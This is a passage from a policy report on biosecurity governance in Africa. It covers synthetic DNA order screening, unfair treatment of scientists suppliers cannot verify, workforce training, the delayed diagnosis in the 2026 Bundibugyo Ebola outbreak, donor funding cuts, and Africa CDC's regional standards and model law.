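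The European proposal would apply more broadly than the American policy because it doesn't depend on who paid for the research. It would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, with audits by member states and fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. It would also require suppliers to report suspicious transactions. Legislators can still change these provisions before adopting them.

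China's decision may matter just as much, given how many providers it has. Two major Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, belong to the industry consortium and attest that they screen. ChinaTalk argues that the United States and China should include screening in their talks on AI, because it places little burden on AI developers and doesn't require either government to give up a core interest. This is persuasive, although American suspicion of Chinese biotechnology companies would make it difficult to share information about individual customers. Other countries would benefit from an agreement but would have no say in it.

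### Free software and a shared standard

A provider in Nairobi can screen orders without waiting for any of these governments. IBBIS offers free, open-source screening software called commec, along with resources for verifying customers. The software comes from the Common Mechanism, a project that IBBIS developed with experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America. IBBIS runs the project from Switzerland so that it doesn't appear to belong to any one country's system, which is an advantage for governments that remember the arguments over export controls.

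Free screening software removes one expense, but a provider still needs staff to install it, keep its reference data up to date and review the orders it flags. A five-person company may not employ anyone with the right training. Small providers could share a reviewer, though they would need to protect customers' confidential designs from competitors.

IBBIS also runs the DNA Screening Standards Consortium, which brings together companies, researchers and others to agree on definitions and minimum expectations. At present, one provider may flag a sequence that another ships. A common definition would help regulators compare companies and help new providers know when their screening is sufficient. Zakaria and colleagues describe participation in such initiatives as voluntary and uneven.

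Little public information is available about who belongs to the consortium's African workstream or what it has produced. IBBIS's best-documented work on the continent is the interviews in 15 countries and an analysis of governance gaps, which it published in 2025 in connection with the SynBio 4.0 Africa meeting. This is useful groundwork, but a small company would get more from a two-page procedure that explained what to check, what to write down and whom to call.

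Zakaria and colleagues make a strong case for having new providers start with basic sequence checks, simple customer checks, good records and a named person who handles suspicious orders, then add more over time. They warn that rich countries now write guidance about AI-designed sequences and functional prediction as if every supplier had already mastered the basics. A company that can't meet those expectations may decide not to take part.

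Two of the four researchers work for IBBIS and SecureDNA, which provide screening tools, so these two have an interest in more companies adopting such tools. All four acknowledge that nobody has yet piloted their step-by-step approach. A weak check could become permanent and give false reassurance. A regulator could reduce that danger by setting a date for the next step when it introduces the first one.

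Some African researchers think the discussion concentrates too much on the order itself. Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues (2026) wrote *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* from SynBio4ALL Africa, an organisation in Kampala. They consider sequence and customer checks essential but no longer sufficient alone, partly because synthesis capacity is spread around the world and legal responsibility is unclear. If a scientist in Ghana uses an American design tool and a Kenyan reseller to buy DNA made in China, it is hard to tell who should be held responsible for any harm. National rules in Ghana and Kenya could at least settle the duties of the scientist and the reseller.

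### Customers a supplier can't verify

Better screening could also cast suspicion on honest scientists at institutions that reviewers don't know. A reviewer in California will recognise a famous university and probably know how to reach its biosafety office, but may never have heard of a good agricultural institute in northern Nigeria. The institute's website may be out of date, and a scientist there may write from a Gmail account because her institutional email is unreliable. These details resemble the warning signs reviewers learn to look for, even though they aren't grounds for suspecting her.

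*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (Rose, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) identifies customer screening as one of five areas with practical problems for policymakers to solve. Zakaria and colleagues note that the criteria for judging whether a customer is legitimate are often qualitative and open to interpretation. A reviewer applying such criteria to a long queue of orders will tend to trust familiar customers. A supplier also loses very little by refusing a small order from an unfamiliar country, while approving the wrong order could ruin its reputation.

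No one knows how often suppliers refuse or delay such orders. The African interviews suggest that it isn't yet a common problem, because the researchers encountered little screening. But those interviews took place before the new American policy, and the EU's law is still to come. The problem should be addressed before suppliers write their new procedures in 2027.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. More than 80% of providers should screen both orders and customers, 90% should correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and legitimate customers should still be able to get genetic material cheaply and easily. These are good targets, but worldwide averages could hide a regional failure. With 700 providers, the world could meet the first target even if nearly 140 companies,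 all in the Global South, did no screening. Access should also be measured by region, using figures such as the share of legitimate orders from African institutions that suppliers refuse and the average delay for the rest.

Sentinel Bio also wants public information to leave attackers unsure which providers might let a dangerous order through. A public map of who screens could work against that aim. Publishing countries' laws seems fairly harmless, and honest buyers need to find companies that screen. But a list of companies that don't screen would be better shared only with regulators.

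The most practical remedy for the access problem is for a trusted institution in the customer's country to vouch for the customer. A national research council could keep a list of legitimate laboratories, with a current telephone number for each biosafety officer, and answer suppliers' questions within two working days. Uganda's council already issues research permits, so it has much of this information. Small neighbouring states could share a list and perhaps adopt common minimum screening standards. Before refusing an order, suppliers should tell the customer what evidence is missing and allow time to provide it.

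Without waiting for parliament, the same council could require anyone who spends its grants on synthetic DNA to use a supplier that screens orders, as the American policy does. If such a supplier costs more, the grant should cover the difference so that the rule doesn't take money from the researchers who have least. Masisi and colleagues want African institutions to agree on baseline expectations for screening, and a funding condition would be a quick way to try some out. It wouldn't cover private buyers or research paid for from abroad, so a country with a growing private biotechnology industry would eventually need a law as well.

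## Staff, outbreak detection and funding

A research council that requires its grantees to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders must also employ someone to check that the grantees comply. Biosafety committees, inspectorates and model evaluators need trained staff too, and they often compete for the same few people. If all of these checks fail, a country has to rely on its doctors and laboratories to notice an outbreak. Foreign donors have paid for much of this capacity in poorer countries, and the largest donor, the United States, has been withdrawing its funding.

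### Training and careers

The number of African countries with some biosecurity training rose from 14 in 2021 to 21 by 2026, and the number with biosafety training rose from 14 to 26. The Africa Health Security Index, which collected these figures, found that most programmes were still ad hoc, with no common standard or requirement to attend. The figures are for countries, not people trained, so a handful of workshops could be enough to add a country to the total.

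A laboratory technician in Malawi might attend a five-day course on securing pathogens, then return to a job whose description doesn't mention biosecurity and get no extra pay for her new skills. If she left for a private clinic two years later, her old laboratory would have to wait for the next course to train a replacement. To turn biosecurity into a profession, a government would have to create permanent posts, agree on a qualification that staff must renew, and require laboratories to employ someone who holds it. A ministry would then have to pay salaries every year, whereas a donor can pay for a course once.

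Longer programmes exist, but they are small. Brown University's Pandemic Center runs a biosecurity fellowship with African partners, and its staff write in Daily Maverick that the 2026 group has 36 members from more than 15 countries. Each year, five to seven participants get a year-long placement with an organisation such as IBBIS or Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency. The Carnegie Corporation of New York is paying for three years of this. Some fellows may go on to run national agencies, but two or three people per country are too few to review all of its research.

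Field epidemiology is a better model. Field epidemiologists go to the site of an outbreak, find out who is ill and work out how the disease is spreading. Their advanced training usually lasts about two years and takes place on the job, often in a health ministry that can employ them afterwards. The share of African countries with at least one trained field epidemiologist per 200,000 people rose from 28% in 2021 to 52% in 2026.

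Thailand has trained field epidemiologists since 1980 and Brazil since 2000, so other regions may not all share Africa's shortage. But Asia and Latin America have no recent index that counts biosecurity or biosafety training in the same way. Field epidemiologists can't fill the gap on review committees, because investigating an outbreak takes different skills from judging a proposed experiment.

Reviewing AI-assisted biology takes further skills. Masisi and colleagues want evaluators who understand how a model influences a scientist's choices, how much expertise it replaces and whether it can run repeated rounds of experiments by itself. They also point to a lack of digital audit systems and advanced genomic forensics, which investigators would need to trace a suspicious sequence to its source. A reviewer of the Lagos livestock vaccine would have to judge whether the design tool is reliable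 for proteins so unlike natural ones, and whether a change that helps the virus enter cattle cells might also help it enter human cells. A committee would do better to pair a virologist with a computational biologist than to search for one person who can answer both questions. Africa CDC's certification courses don't yet have a level that covers this work.

### Detection after prevention fails

A committee can overlook a risk, a supplier can ship the wrong order, and a laboratory can have an accident. If an outbreak follows, the damage depends heavily on how soon someone notices it. If cases double every week, a delay of three weeks means eight times as many patients to find and treat. Surveillance can detect an outbreak without anyone knowing which AI model a person used, where the DNA came from or whether the release was deliberate. But it can't prevent the first infections, and it works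 only if someone reports the illness and a laboratory has a test that can identify the cause.

Many health agencies aim to detect an outbreak within seven days, notify the authorities within one more, and complete the first steps of a response within another seven. The Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2026 missed the detection target. It was caused by Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the species behind most of Congo's earlier Ebola outbreaks. Most of the dates below come from the first outbreak notice by WHO (2026). The date of the first test comes from Jean-Jacques Muyembe, head of Congo's national biomedical research institute, as quoted by Michigan Public (2026).

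| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | The first known patient, a health worker who later dies in the city of Bunia, falls ill |
| 30 April | A laboratory tests the first samples and finds no Ebola |
| 5 May | WHO receives an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area where four health workers have died within four days |
| 11 May | A hospital in Uganda admits a man who has travelled from Congo |
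| 13 May | A rapid response team investigates in Mongbwalu and neighbouring Rwampara |
| 14–15 May | The national laboratory in Kinshasa identifies the virus, and Congo declares an outbreak |

The Daily Maverick article reports a gap of three weeks or more between the first deaths and laboratory confirmation. That is about right, although WHO's dates give 20 or 21 days from the first known symptoms, not from the first death. Congo's government dates the first death to 24 April, according to WZID. WHO's notice refers to a "four-week detection gap", which its own dates don't support. The virus had probably been spreading for longer than any of these figures, since the first known patient was a health worker who may well have caught it from someone undiagnosed. By 15 May there were 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths, but laboratories had confirmed only a few of them.

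### Why the first tests were negative

The laboratory in Bunia used GeneXpert, a machine that automatically tests for specific pieces of a virus's genetic material. According to MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026), the Ebola test that health workers had most often used on this machine detects only the Zaire species. The negative results were therefore correct for Zaire but misleading, because they could not rule out other Ebola species.

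A second mistake made the delay worse. According to MyJoyOnline, Muyembe told reporters that the Bunia laboratory set the negative samples aside when it should have sent them on. The laboratory had no sequencing equipment to identify other species, and only laboratories in Kinshasa and rebel-held Goma could do that. A standing rule to forward samples from any cluster of unexplained deaths, whatever the first test finds, would cost little more than the transport. Fighting in Ituri, the province around Bunia, makes transport difficult, but under such a rule the laboratory would at least have sent the samples.

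Doctors had little to alert them either. Only 5% to 10% of confirmed patients bleed, so the disease is easy to mistake for malaria (WAM's *WHO warns of high child death rate in DR Congo Ebola outbreak* (2026)). Clinical suspicion can make up for a missing test, as it did in the Indian state of Kerala in 2018. Doctors there noticed similar symptoms in a second member of one family, and a laboratory confirmed Nipah virus within days.

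The standard test missed Bundibugyo, a natural virus known since 2007. It could also miss a virus altered with a design tool if the change affected the part of the genome that the test looks for. Sequencing is a better defence because it can read genetic material that nobody expected to find. Forty-eight African countries now have some sequencing capacity, according to the Brown University Pandemic Center's *Africa’s Health Security Capacity Has Improved, but No Country is Adequately Prepared* (2026). But Congo also had sequencers, and they could not help Bunia until the samples reached Kinshasa.

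Uganda identified the virus faster. A hospital took a sample from the traveller when it admitted him on 11 May, and a government laboratory identified Bundibugyo four days later. Uganda's outbreak ended in July after 20 confirmed cases (Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026)). Laboratory work only partly explains this outcome, because Uganda also had no war in the affected area and far fewer patients to trace.

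In Congo, the outbreak had caused 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths by 17 November, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Nobody knows how many of these deaths an earlier diagnosis would have prevented, because conflict and the lack of an approved vaccine would have hampered the response anyway. On 5 June, Africa CDC and WHO asked donors for $518 million to fight the outbreak and prepare other African countries for it (WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026)). Only part of that sum is due to the delay, but even a small part would pay for many couriers.

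Ebola testing has improved greatly since May. WHO Africa (2026) reports that placing testing machines near the affected communities has cut waiting times. The number of laboratories able to diagnose the disease has grown from two to more than two dozen, according to a joint statement by the UN and its partners (allAfrica, *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak*, 2026). Even so, Africa CDC's director-general, Jean Kaseya, said in November that more than 80% of new patients were not on any list of known contacts (The Rio Times, *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases*, 2026). In the three weeks before WHO's November notice, 452 of 720 deaths occurred outside treatment centres. The machines can't help people who stay at home, and health workers who might persuade them to come in are being paid late, according to the joint statement.

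### Detection across Africa

Central Africa already had the lowest score for detection and reporting in the Africa Health Security Index, whose data collection ended in January 2026, before this outbreak.

| Region | Score in 2021 | Score in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Africa | 27.3 | 52.7 | +25.4 |
| Western Africa | 28.6 | 50.6 | +22.0 |
| Eastern Africa | 28.7 | 50.3 | +21.6 |
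| Northern Africa | 26.9 | 44.2 | +17.3 |
| Central Africa | 16.3 | 26.7 | +10.4 |

Central Africa is now roughly where Northern Africa was in 2021. The index attributes its weakness partly to thin laboratory coverage and slow sample transport, which both contributed to the delay in Ituri. Central Africa also scores much lower than Eastern Africa on electronic disease reporting, at 44.4% compared with 92.9%.

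The averages show less about whether anyone acts on the data. Eight of the nine Central African countries showed evidence of ongoing surveillance, but no country in Central or Western Africa analysed its data daily, and only 10% of Southern African countries did. Wastewater testing, which can detect a disease before patients reach a hospital, is similarly uneven. Sixteen African countries have a national programme, and another 36 have only some activity, often polio surveillance. The polio projects are a useful start because staff could test the sewage they already collect for other diseases too.

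### Who has paid

The United States has funded foreign laboratories through both security and health programmes. Congress set up a threat-reduction programme in 1991 to secure Soviet weapons, and the Defense Department later used it to protect pathogen collections in other regions, including Africa and Asia. American health agencies trained epidemiologists and equipped laboratories to deal with diseases such as HIV and influenza. Security funding will cover a lock on a freezer of anthrax but is less likely to cover malaria tests, so a ministry may need several donors to equip one building.

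Canada has paid through its own weapons threat-reduction programme, which Daily Maverick lists among the backers of the biosafety and biosecurity initiative that Africa CDC launched in 2019. The list also includes two American non-profits, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Open Philanthropy Project, and two US government agencies, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

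Canada and the United States also belong to the Global Partnership, a group of governments that has coordinated projects against weapons of mass destruction since 2002. In 2020, it started a programme on deliberate biological threats in Africa. The programme encouraged states to file the annual reports that members of the Biological Weapons Convention have agreed to share with each other. The number of African countries that had filed a report within the previous three years rose from 13 in 2021 to 34 in 2026. UN staff also helped these countries, so the Global Partnership was only partly responsible for the increase. Producing a report also costs much less than building a secure laboratory.

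The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, gives low- and middle-income countries grants for surveillance, laboratories and health workers. It is therefore a natural source of money for outbreak detection, though a less obvious one for testing AI models.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, the US government closed its aid agency, USAID, and moved the surviving programmes to the State Department. President Trump's budget for the 2026 fiscal year proposed further reductions, which Think Global Health adds up:

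- $6.2 billion from USAID's global health programmes
- $3.6 billion from the CDC, including the closure of its Global Health Center
- $18 billion from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research

The total, $27.8 billion, greatly overstates what poorer countries stood to lose. Nearly two-thirds of it would have come from the NIH, which spends most of its money inside the United States, and much of USAID's health budget went to treating diseases such as HIV. The cuts were also only requests to Congress, which sets the final amounts. In July 2025, Congress did cancel about $9 billion of spending it had already approved, mostly foreign aid. None of these sums shows how much was for biosecurity.

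WHO has also lost money. Think Global Health puts its shortfall at $2.5 billion after the withdrawal of the United States, which had provided about a fifth of its resources. As a result, WHO has delayed surveillance work and cut staff. This is the clearest example of work slowing or stopping, but the effect on individual laboratories in Africa or Asia is much harder to trace.

The Zaire-only test that contributed to Congo's late diagnosis was in use long before the 2025 cuts. Having fewer staff may have slowed reporting from Mongbwalu, but WHO's notice doesn't mention it. The notice cites doctors' low suspicion of Ebola, other diseases in the area that cause fever, and the conflict.

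African governments haven't visibly filled the gap. The number of countries with public evidence of spending their own money on epidemic preparedness fell from 33 (61%) in 2021 to 22 (41%) in 2026, though some may have kept spending and stopped publishing the figures. Western Africa's score for financing commitments has fallen by about 10 points since 2019 while its overall preparedness score has risen by more than 10, which would make sense if donors had paid for many of the improvements. If so, Africa CDC's aim for African sources to pay for most biosecurity work by 2030 will be difficult to meet.

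### The case for surveillance first

A health minister who can afford only one new programme has a strong case for choosing surveillance and laboratories over AI oversight. Natural outbreaks are certain to happen, while AI-designed human viruses are still hypothetical. A better laboratory network helps against Ebola, cholera, a laboratory accident and an attack, so even a minister who was sure that an AI-assisted attack was coming would want much of the same equipment.

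National AI rules also cover only a small part of the danger to a small country, because anyone who misuses a design tool will probably do it abroad, beyond the reach of a biosafety committee in Lilongwe. The rules take up scarce staff as well. A molecular biologist who spends a month drafting guidance on biological design tools can't test samples during that time, and there may be nobody else to do it. Thousands of people died in Congo after doctors used the wrong test, so a unit to evaluate language models would seem a strange first priority.

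The usual objection to new laboratories is that they bring dangerous samples together in one place, where staff can become infected and thieves or soldiers can break in. Congo now has more than two dozen laboratories handling blood that may contain a virus with no approved vaccine. Once the emergency ends, someone will have to decide which samples to keep, where to store them and who may have access to them. If nobody has planned or paid for this, spending on detection will have created a new security problem.

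This is a good argument for ordinary biosafety and biosecurity, but not for rules about AI, because a locked freezer protects a sample whether or not the lab uses AI design tools.

The better argument for AI-specific rules is that some of them cost very little. Masisi and colleagues want review forms to include questions about AI, which might take a committee ten hours a year. Cancelling that work wouldn't save enough to buy a single sequencer. The objection that other needs come first therefore defeats the case for an expensive national unit for testing models, at least in a country with no AI developers and few virologists, but it has little force against adding questions to a form.

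A minister with a small budget should put most of the money into surveillance and require every laboratory grant to include training, secure storage and a plan for destroying samples. Committees can add the AI questions in the meantime. Countries such as India and Brazil, which have large biotechnology industries and more specialists, have less reason to delay testing AI models.

### Evidence that could change the order

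A research council could test the new forms cheaply by picking 20 university committees, giving the questions about AI to a randomly chosen half, and recording how long reviews take and how often an answer leads a committee to change an experiment. If a year of declarations changed nothing, the council should drop the questions or ask better ones. The case for training specialist reviewers would be much stronger if the answers regularly revealed experiments that needed tighter containment.

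Ministries should also measure what their surveillance spending achieves. The most useful figure is the number of days between the first patient's symptoms and a correct diagnosis, which they could compare before and after a new laboratory opens. They could test the system without waiting for an outbreak by sending a district laboratory harmless samples that its standard test can't identify and checking whether staff forward them. If better equipment hasn't shortened the delay, the next grant might be better spent on wages, transport or training.

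Better records of laboratory accidents would show how much danger new laboratories add, and whether it comes from AI-assisted experiments or from broken equipment and tired staff. If a larger trial than Hong and colleagues', using current AI models, found a clear increase in what beginners can do in a laboratory, that would justify moving some money from detection to prevention, even in a poor country. It would also strengthen the case for faster detection, because more people would be capable of causing an outbreak.

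## Regional biosecurity institutions in Africa

A health ministry with two biosafety officers can't write laboratory standards, train inspectors and draft a biosecurity law all at once. In Africa, such a ministry can get help from Africa CDC, the African Union's public health agency. But Africa CDC can't pass laws in the Union's 55 member states or close unsafe laboratories, so its standards have legal force only where a government adopts them.

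### How Africa CDC works

African governments set up Africa CDC in 2017, soon after an Ebola epidemic killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. It is based in Addis Ababa and has regional coordination centres in Egypt, Gabon, Kenya, Nigeria and Zambia. In 2022, heads of state gave it more independence from the rest of the African Union. It can now declare a continental health emergency, as it did over mpox in 2024, but national governments still decide how to respond.

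The regional centres work with national public health institutes, which in many countries run disease surveillance and the main reference laboratory. For example, if Africa CDC writes a standard for storing dangerous pathogens, its centre in Lusaka can explain the standard to Zambia's institute and train the staff, and the institute can apply it in its own laboratories. Universities and private companies can ignore the standard unless the Zambian government makes it compulsory.

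Africa CDC has no one to hand work to in countries where the national public health institute is very weak or does not exist. Its development plan for 2025 to 2027, *National Public Health Institutes in Africa*, therefore aims for an institute in every member state, with a legal mandate and enough money to do its job.

### Results of the first five-year plan

Africa CDC launched its Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative in 2019. The agency asked governments in each region what they lacked, then wrote the *Biosafety and Biosecurity Initiative 2021-2025 Strategic Plan*. The fullest account of the results is Africa CDC's *End-Term Evaluation of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention Biosafety* plan, which gathered input from 297 people in 53 member states between April and June 2025.

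| Part of the plan | Target | Result by mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biosafety and biosecurity staff at Africa CDC | A full team | 40% of the intended number |
| Regional working groups | 5 | 5, which held 100 meetings |
| States given training and help with legal drafting | 10 | 8 |
| States with a roadmap for changing their laws | 12 | 7 |
| States with a finished plan for domestication | 12 | 2 |
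| High-risk laboratories certified | 15 | 4 |

The plan was most successful in work Africa CDC could do itself, such as setting up groups and running courses, and least successful where governments had to change their laws or laboratories had to rebuild.

The training programme covers safety cabinets, biological risk management, the upkeep of high-containment laboratories, and waste. Students begin in a classroom, then show that they can apply what they have learned, and can go on to expert-level work in the field. By mid-2025, 315 people had passed the first level and 45 had started the second. *Africa CDC Unveils New Biosafety and Biosecurity Strategy to Strengthen Health Security* (Ngailo, 2026) gives a total of more than 650. Either the programme doubled in about a year or the newer figure includes people who took other courses.

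Neither figure measures whether laboratories became safer. Trainees praised the courses, but a member of the programme's examination committee told the evaluators: "We know we have trained people, but whether they have improved, we cannot tell." The programme ran through a regional training centre only in Southern, Eastern and Western Africa, not in Central Africa, which has the continent's weakest outbreak detection.

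Africa CDC also certifies laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens and rates them with up to five stars. A laboratory applies, prepares with a checklist and then hosts a team of assessors, normally for two days. The Uganda Virus Research Institute was the first to pass. It expected its certificate by September 2024 but received it in April 2025. Ghana's Noguchi Memorial Institute first got three stars, then a fourth after it supplied more evidence, including an explanation that its jointed floor followed a Japanese earthquake-resistant design.

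That flexibility is sensible, since a rigid checklist would fail good laboratories over details. But several assessors said two days was too short to inspect a high-containment laboratory and write a proper report, so a certificate may be less reassuring than it looks. The number of certified laboratories is also uncertain, because the evaluation gives four in one place and three in another.

Ethiopia may have found a quicker way to spread the standard. An Ethiopian respondent told the evaluators that the country had adapted the checklist for level 2 laboratories, which handle moderate-risk organisms, and used it to certify 16 of them. If so, Ethiopia certified four times as many laboratories as Africa CDC did, though for less dangerous work.

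### A model law and the states that are using it

The initiative's most ambitious product is a regional legal framework for biosafety and biosecurity, essentially a model law. Heads of state adopted it, but no government has to sign or ratify it, and each can copy all, part or none of it.

To use the framework, a government first lists its existing laws and compares them with Africa CDC's checklist. It then writes a roadmap for filling the gaps, drafts the new legal text, and takes it to cabinet and, if necessary, parliament. By mid-2025, eight states (14.5% of the African Union's members) had formally begun this process: Botswana, Burkina Faso, Eswatini, Lesotho, Sierra Leone, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. According to the evaluation, two states are in the early stages of turning the framework into national law.

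In a slide presentation that July, Africa CDC (2025) went much further, describing domestication as "done in 7 Countries". The same number of states had roadmaps in the evaluation. A roadmap is a plan to change the law and provides no legal basis for prosecuting a negligent laboratory.

Writing the continental framework into national law can be slow, as it has been in Zimbabwe. The country asked for help in 2023, and Africa CDC arranged a review of its laws and a workshop in early 2024. *Zimbabwe Joins Continental Effort to Strengthen Biosafety and Biosecurity Legal Frameworks* (2025), published by the African Society for Laboratory Medicine, which helps run the initiative, dates the official start of domestication to a workshop in Mutare in April 2025. Zimbabwean officials sensibly planned to combine duties scattered across several ministries in one legal instrument, but they still needed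 approval from the cabinet or the president.

Progress often stalled because governments had not settled which ministry should be in charge. One respondent said responsibility for biosafety could fall to the health ministry, the defence ministry or the vice-president's office. Lesotho moved faster because it had a clear lead ministry, political support and donor money. The evaluators also criticised Africa CDC for waiting for governments to ask for help, which favours those that already care about the subject.

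A new consortium could make Africa CDC's legal help more active. It began work in November and will help states review and reform their health laws, according to allAfrica's *Africa CDC Launches Health Law and Preparedness Consortium to Strengthen Preparedness* (2026). Its stated focus is emergencies, including faster access to money, staff and vaccines. The announcement doesn't mention biosecurity, but it would make more sense for the consortium to review biosecurity laws too than to send a second team of lawyers to the same ministry.

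The delay has one advantage for oversight of biological AI, because adding a clause to a draft law is far easier than amending an act. States that are still drafting can require buyers to get synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders, or let regulators ask about AI-assisted design.

### How a treaty becomes binding, and how long it takes

A treaty creates firmer obligations than a model law but has to go through more steps. The African Union's Malabo Convention, which covers cybersecurity and personal data protection, is a useful example because it also deals with a fast-moving technology.

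| Step | Who acts | Malabo Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | African Union officials and government experts | Ministers asked for a text in 2009 |
| Adoption | Heads of state at a summit | June 2014 |
| Signature | Each government, to show that it intends to join | From 2014 |
| Ratification | Each government, usually with its parliament's approval | Senegal was first, in 2016, and the 15th state ratified in May 2023 |
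| Entry into force | Nobody, because it follows automatically from the 15th ratification | June 2023 |
| Domestication | National parliaments and ministries | Depends on the country |

The convention took nine years to enter into force after it was adopted, and it then bound only the states that had ratified it. Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa were not among the first 15 states to ratify. At the same pace, a biosecurity treaty adopted in 2027 would take effect in 2036.

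Countries also differ in how they bring treaties into national law. Kenya's constitution makes a ratified treaty part of Kenyan law, while Nigeria's requires the National Assembly to pass an act first. Even Kenya would need national rules to set penalties and name an enforcement agency, so the difference is smaller in practice.

The Malabo Convention took nine years to enter into force, which is slow even for the African Union. The agreement on a continental free trade area entered into force 14 months after signing, although it needed 22 ratifications. Governments expected that agreement to bring them trade. A biosecurity treaty would bring mostly costs, and nobody would notice its benefit if it worked, so it would probably move at a pace closer to Malabo's.

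A country can also pass laws without the treaty. South Africa passed its own cybercrime law before criminals attacked its National Health Laboratory Service in 2024, and a government that wants rules on dual-use research can legislate for them too. A treaty is more useful for tasks that cross borders, such as getting evidence from police in a neighbouring country.

African governments began consultations on a non-binding health data framework in 2025 and validated it in October 2026, and African Union bodies expect to consider it in 2027, according to Pan-African News Wire's *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework* (2026). National work would follow. The framework would let countries share health data across borders while each keeps control of its own systems. The announcement mentions privacy, cybersecurity and biased algorithms, but not genetic sequences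 that someone could misuse. Officials still have to finalise the text, so they could add a short passage on sequences.

### Biology in the continental AI plans

Ministers endorsed the African Union's Continental AI Strategy in July 2024 as non-binding guidance for governments. Okolo and Raji's summary of the strategy does not list biological misuse as a risk. National governments are responsible for carrying out most of the strategy, usually through their communications or technology ministries, few of which employ anyone who could evaluate a protein design tool.

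The African Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, has an AI roadmap for 2025 to 2030. Masisi and colleagues describe it as a plan for digital industry that includes a continental certification standard for AI. They found no guidance in it on screening genetic sequences, protecting biological data from cyberattacks or overseeing sequence data that crosses borders.

The certification standard is the easiest place to start. AUDA-NEPAD could require applicants to declare whether a product can design or alter biological sequences and, if it can, what tests they have done. Africa CDC could help write the questions. National regulators would then have to require the certificate, at least for public purchases. This would work for a company that sells software to hospitals, but it wouldn't affect a scientist who downloads an open-weight model at home.

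Masisi and colleagues report similar gaps in three other bodies. They found that Africa CDC's certification covers only physical containment and laboratory safety and has no level for people who would check AI-generated designs or screen sequences. The African Society for Laboratory Medicine audits physical laboratories but not biological work done on cloud computers. AfBNet, a biosafety network, has a professional code organised around the four laboratory safety levels and offers little on the spread of dangerous sequences online.

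The references for these findings lead to general academic papers, including one about AI in human resources, rather than the institutions' own documents, which is a good reason to check the findings elsewhere. The finding about Africa CDC's courses holds up, because all four subjects in its training programme are physical. The finding about the laboratory society is less current, because it concerns a strategy that ended in 2025.

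Ngailo reports that Africa CDC's new strategy for 2026 to 2030 addresses AI, advances in biotechnology and "cyber-biosecurity", which means protecting biological data and equipment from digital attack. This is in line with the evaluators' recommendation to work on risks from new technology. But including AI in a strategy doesn't train anyone, so a fifth subject in the training programme, with a practical test on reviewing an AI-assisted proposal, would be a much better sign of progress.

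Africa CDC's genomics advisory group could also help. Zawya's announcement of the group's launch names eight experts, chaired by the biologist Christian Happi, who will advise on subjects including data governance, ethics and common standards. Their recommendations are not binding, but Africa CDC could ask them which kinds of sequence data need protection, a question no African communications ministry is well placed to answer.

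### Paying for the next plan

The new strategy has seven priorities, including laws, training, laboratories and financing, and emphasizes national ownership more than the first plan did. Africa CDC wants domestic and regional sources to fund at least 60% of biosecurity and biosafety activities by 2030, according to the Africa Health Security Index.

Foreign donors, including Canada and the World Bank, supported the first plan, and the evaluation lists dependence on donors among the main threats to the plan's results. ReliefWeb, a United Nations information service, reports that Africa CDC wants governments to raise more money for health through special levies, including "sin taxes", which are usually on products such as alcohol and tobacco. Biosecurity would have to compete with vaccines and nurses' wages for that money.

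The target could be easier to meet than it sounds, depending on what counts as "regional" funding. If a foreign donor gives money to Africa CDC and Africa CDC spends it on a course in Lusaka, an accountant could record the course as regionally funded. A World Bank loan to a government is also hard to classify, because taxpayers repay it later. Africa CDC should publish the current share of regional funding and state how it will count such cases. Otherwise, nobody will be able to tell in 2030 whether African governments are paying more.

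### Who deserves the credit

The clearest regional successes are in individual laboratories. Staff at Noguchi told the evaluators that they had no single standard to follow until Africa CDC supplied a checklist. The Uganda Virus Research Institute used the same checklist as a step towards international accreditation. Staff at both laboratories can say what they changed and why.

The link between regional work and new national rules is much weaker. Six African states have named an agency for dual-use research since 2021, but none of them is among the eight that had begun to write the legal framework into national law, so that process can't explain the new agencies. Africa CDC's courses and meetings may still have influenced the officials involved. South Africa is one of the eight, but its biosecurity score rose mostly because of long-standing national laws.

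The Africa Health Security Index describes the Health Security Partnership in Africa, an international programme, as promising because two of its partners, Morocco and Tunisia, are among the eight countries that record where dangerous pathogens are kept. This is weak evidence because it doesn't explain why the other six countries keep such records. A proper test would compare all the partners with similar countries outside the programme.

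Emergency operations centres are a more plausible success. Africa CDC set a goal of one in every country, and 52 of 54 now have one, up from just over half in 2021. But the COVID-19 pandemic gave every government a strong reason to build one, so Africa CDC probably sped up a change that would have happened anyway.

In 2021, only Comoros and Madagascar had a cross-border arrangement for animal health emergencies, but 36 countries have one now. A single agreement within a regional bloc can add many countries to the count at once, so the increase doesn't represent 34 separate negotiations. It also doesn't show that vets in neighbouring countries have ever worked together.

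Donors also run their own regional projects. Global Partnership's *SIMBA Project Updates April 2026* (2026) describes two that the European Union funded in January. One brought 50 experts from six countries to Lagos to discuss hazardous biological waste, and the other gathered 24 experts from Burundi and the Democratic Republic of the Congo to practise national risk assessments. If Burundi later improves its rules, Africa CDC, the European Union and the Burundian government could each reasonably claim some credit.

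### Reports under the Biological Weapons Convention

The number of African states reporting under the convention rose from 13 to 34 in five years. This rise is a good test of who causes improvement, because the change was large and the task is simple. Members have agreed to file a report every April on subjects such as their high-containment laboratories, vaccine factories, unusual outbreaks and relevant laws. An official in one ministry can collect the answers from the others without a parliamentary vote.

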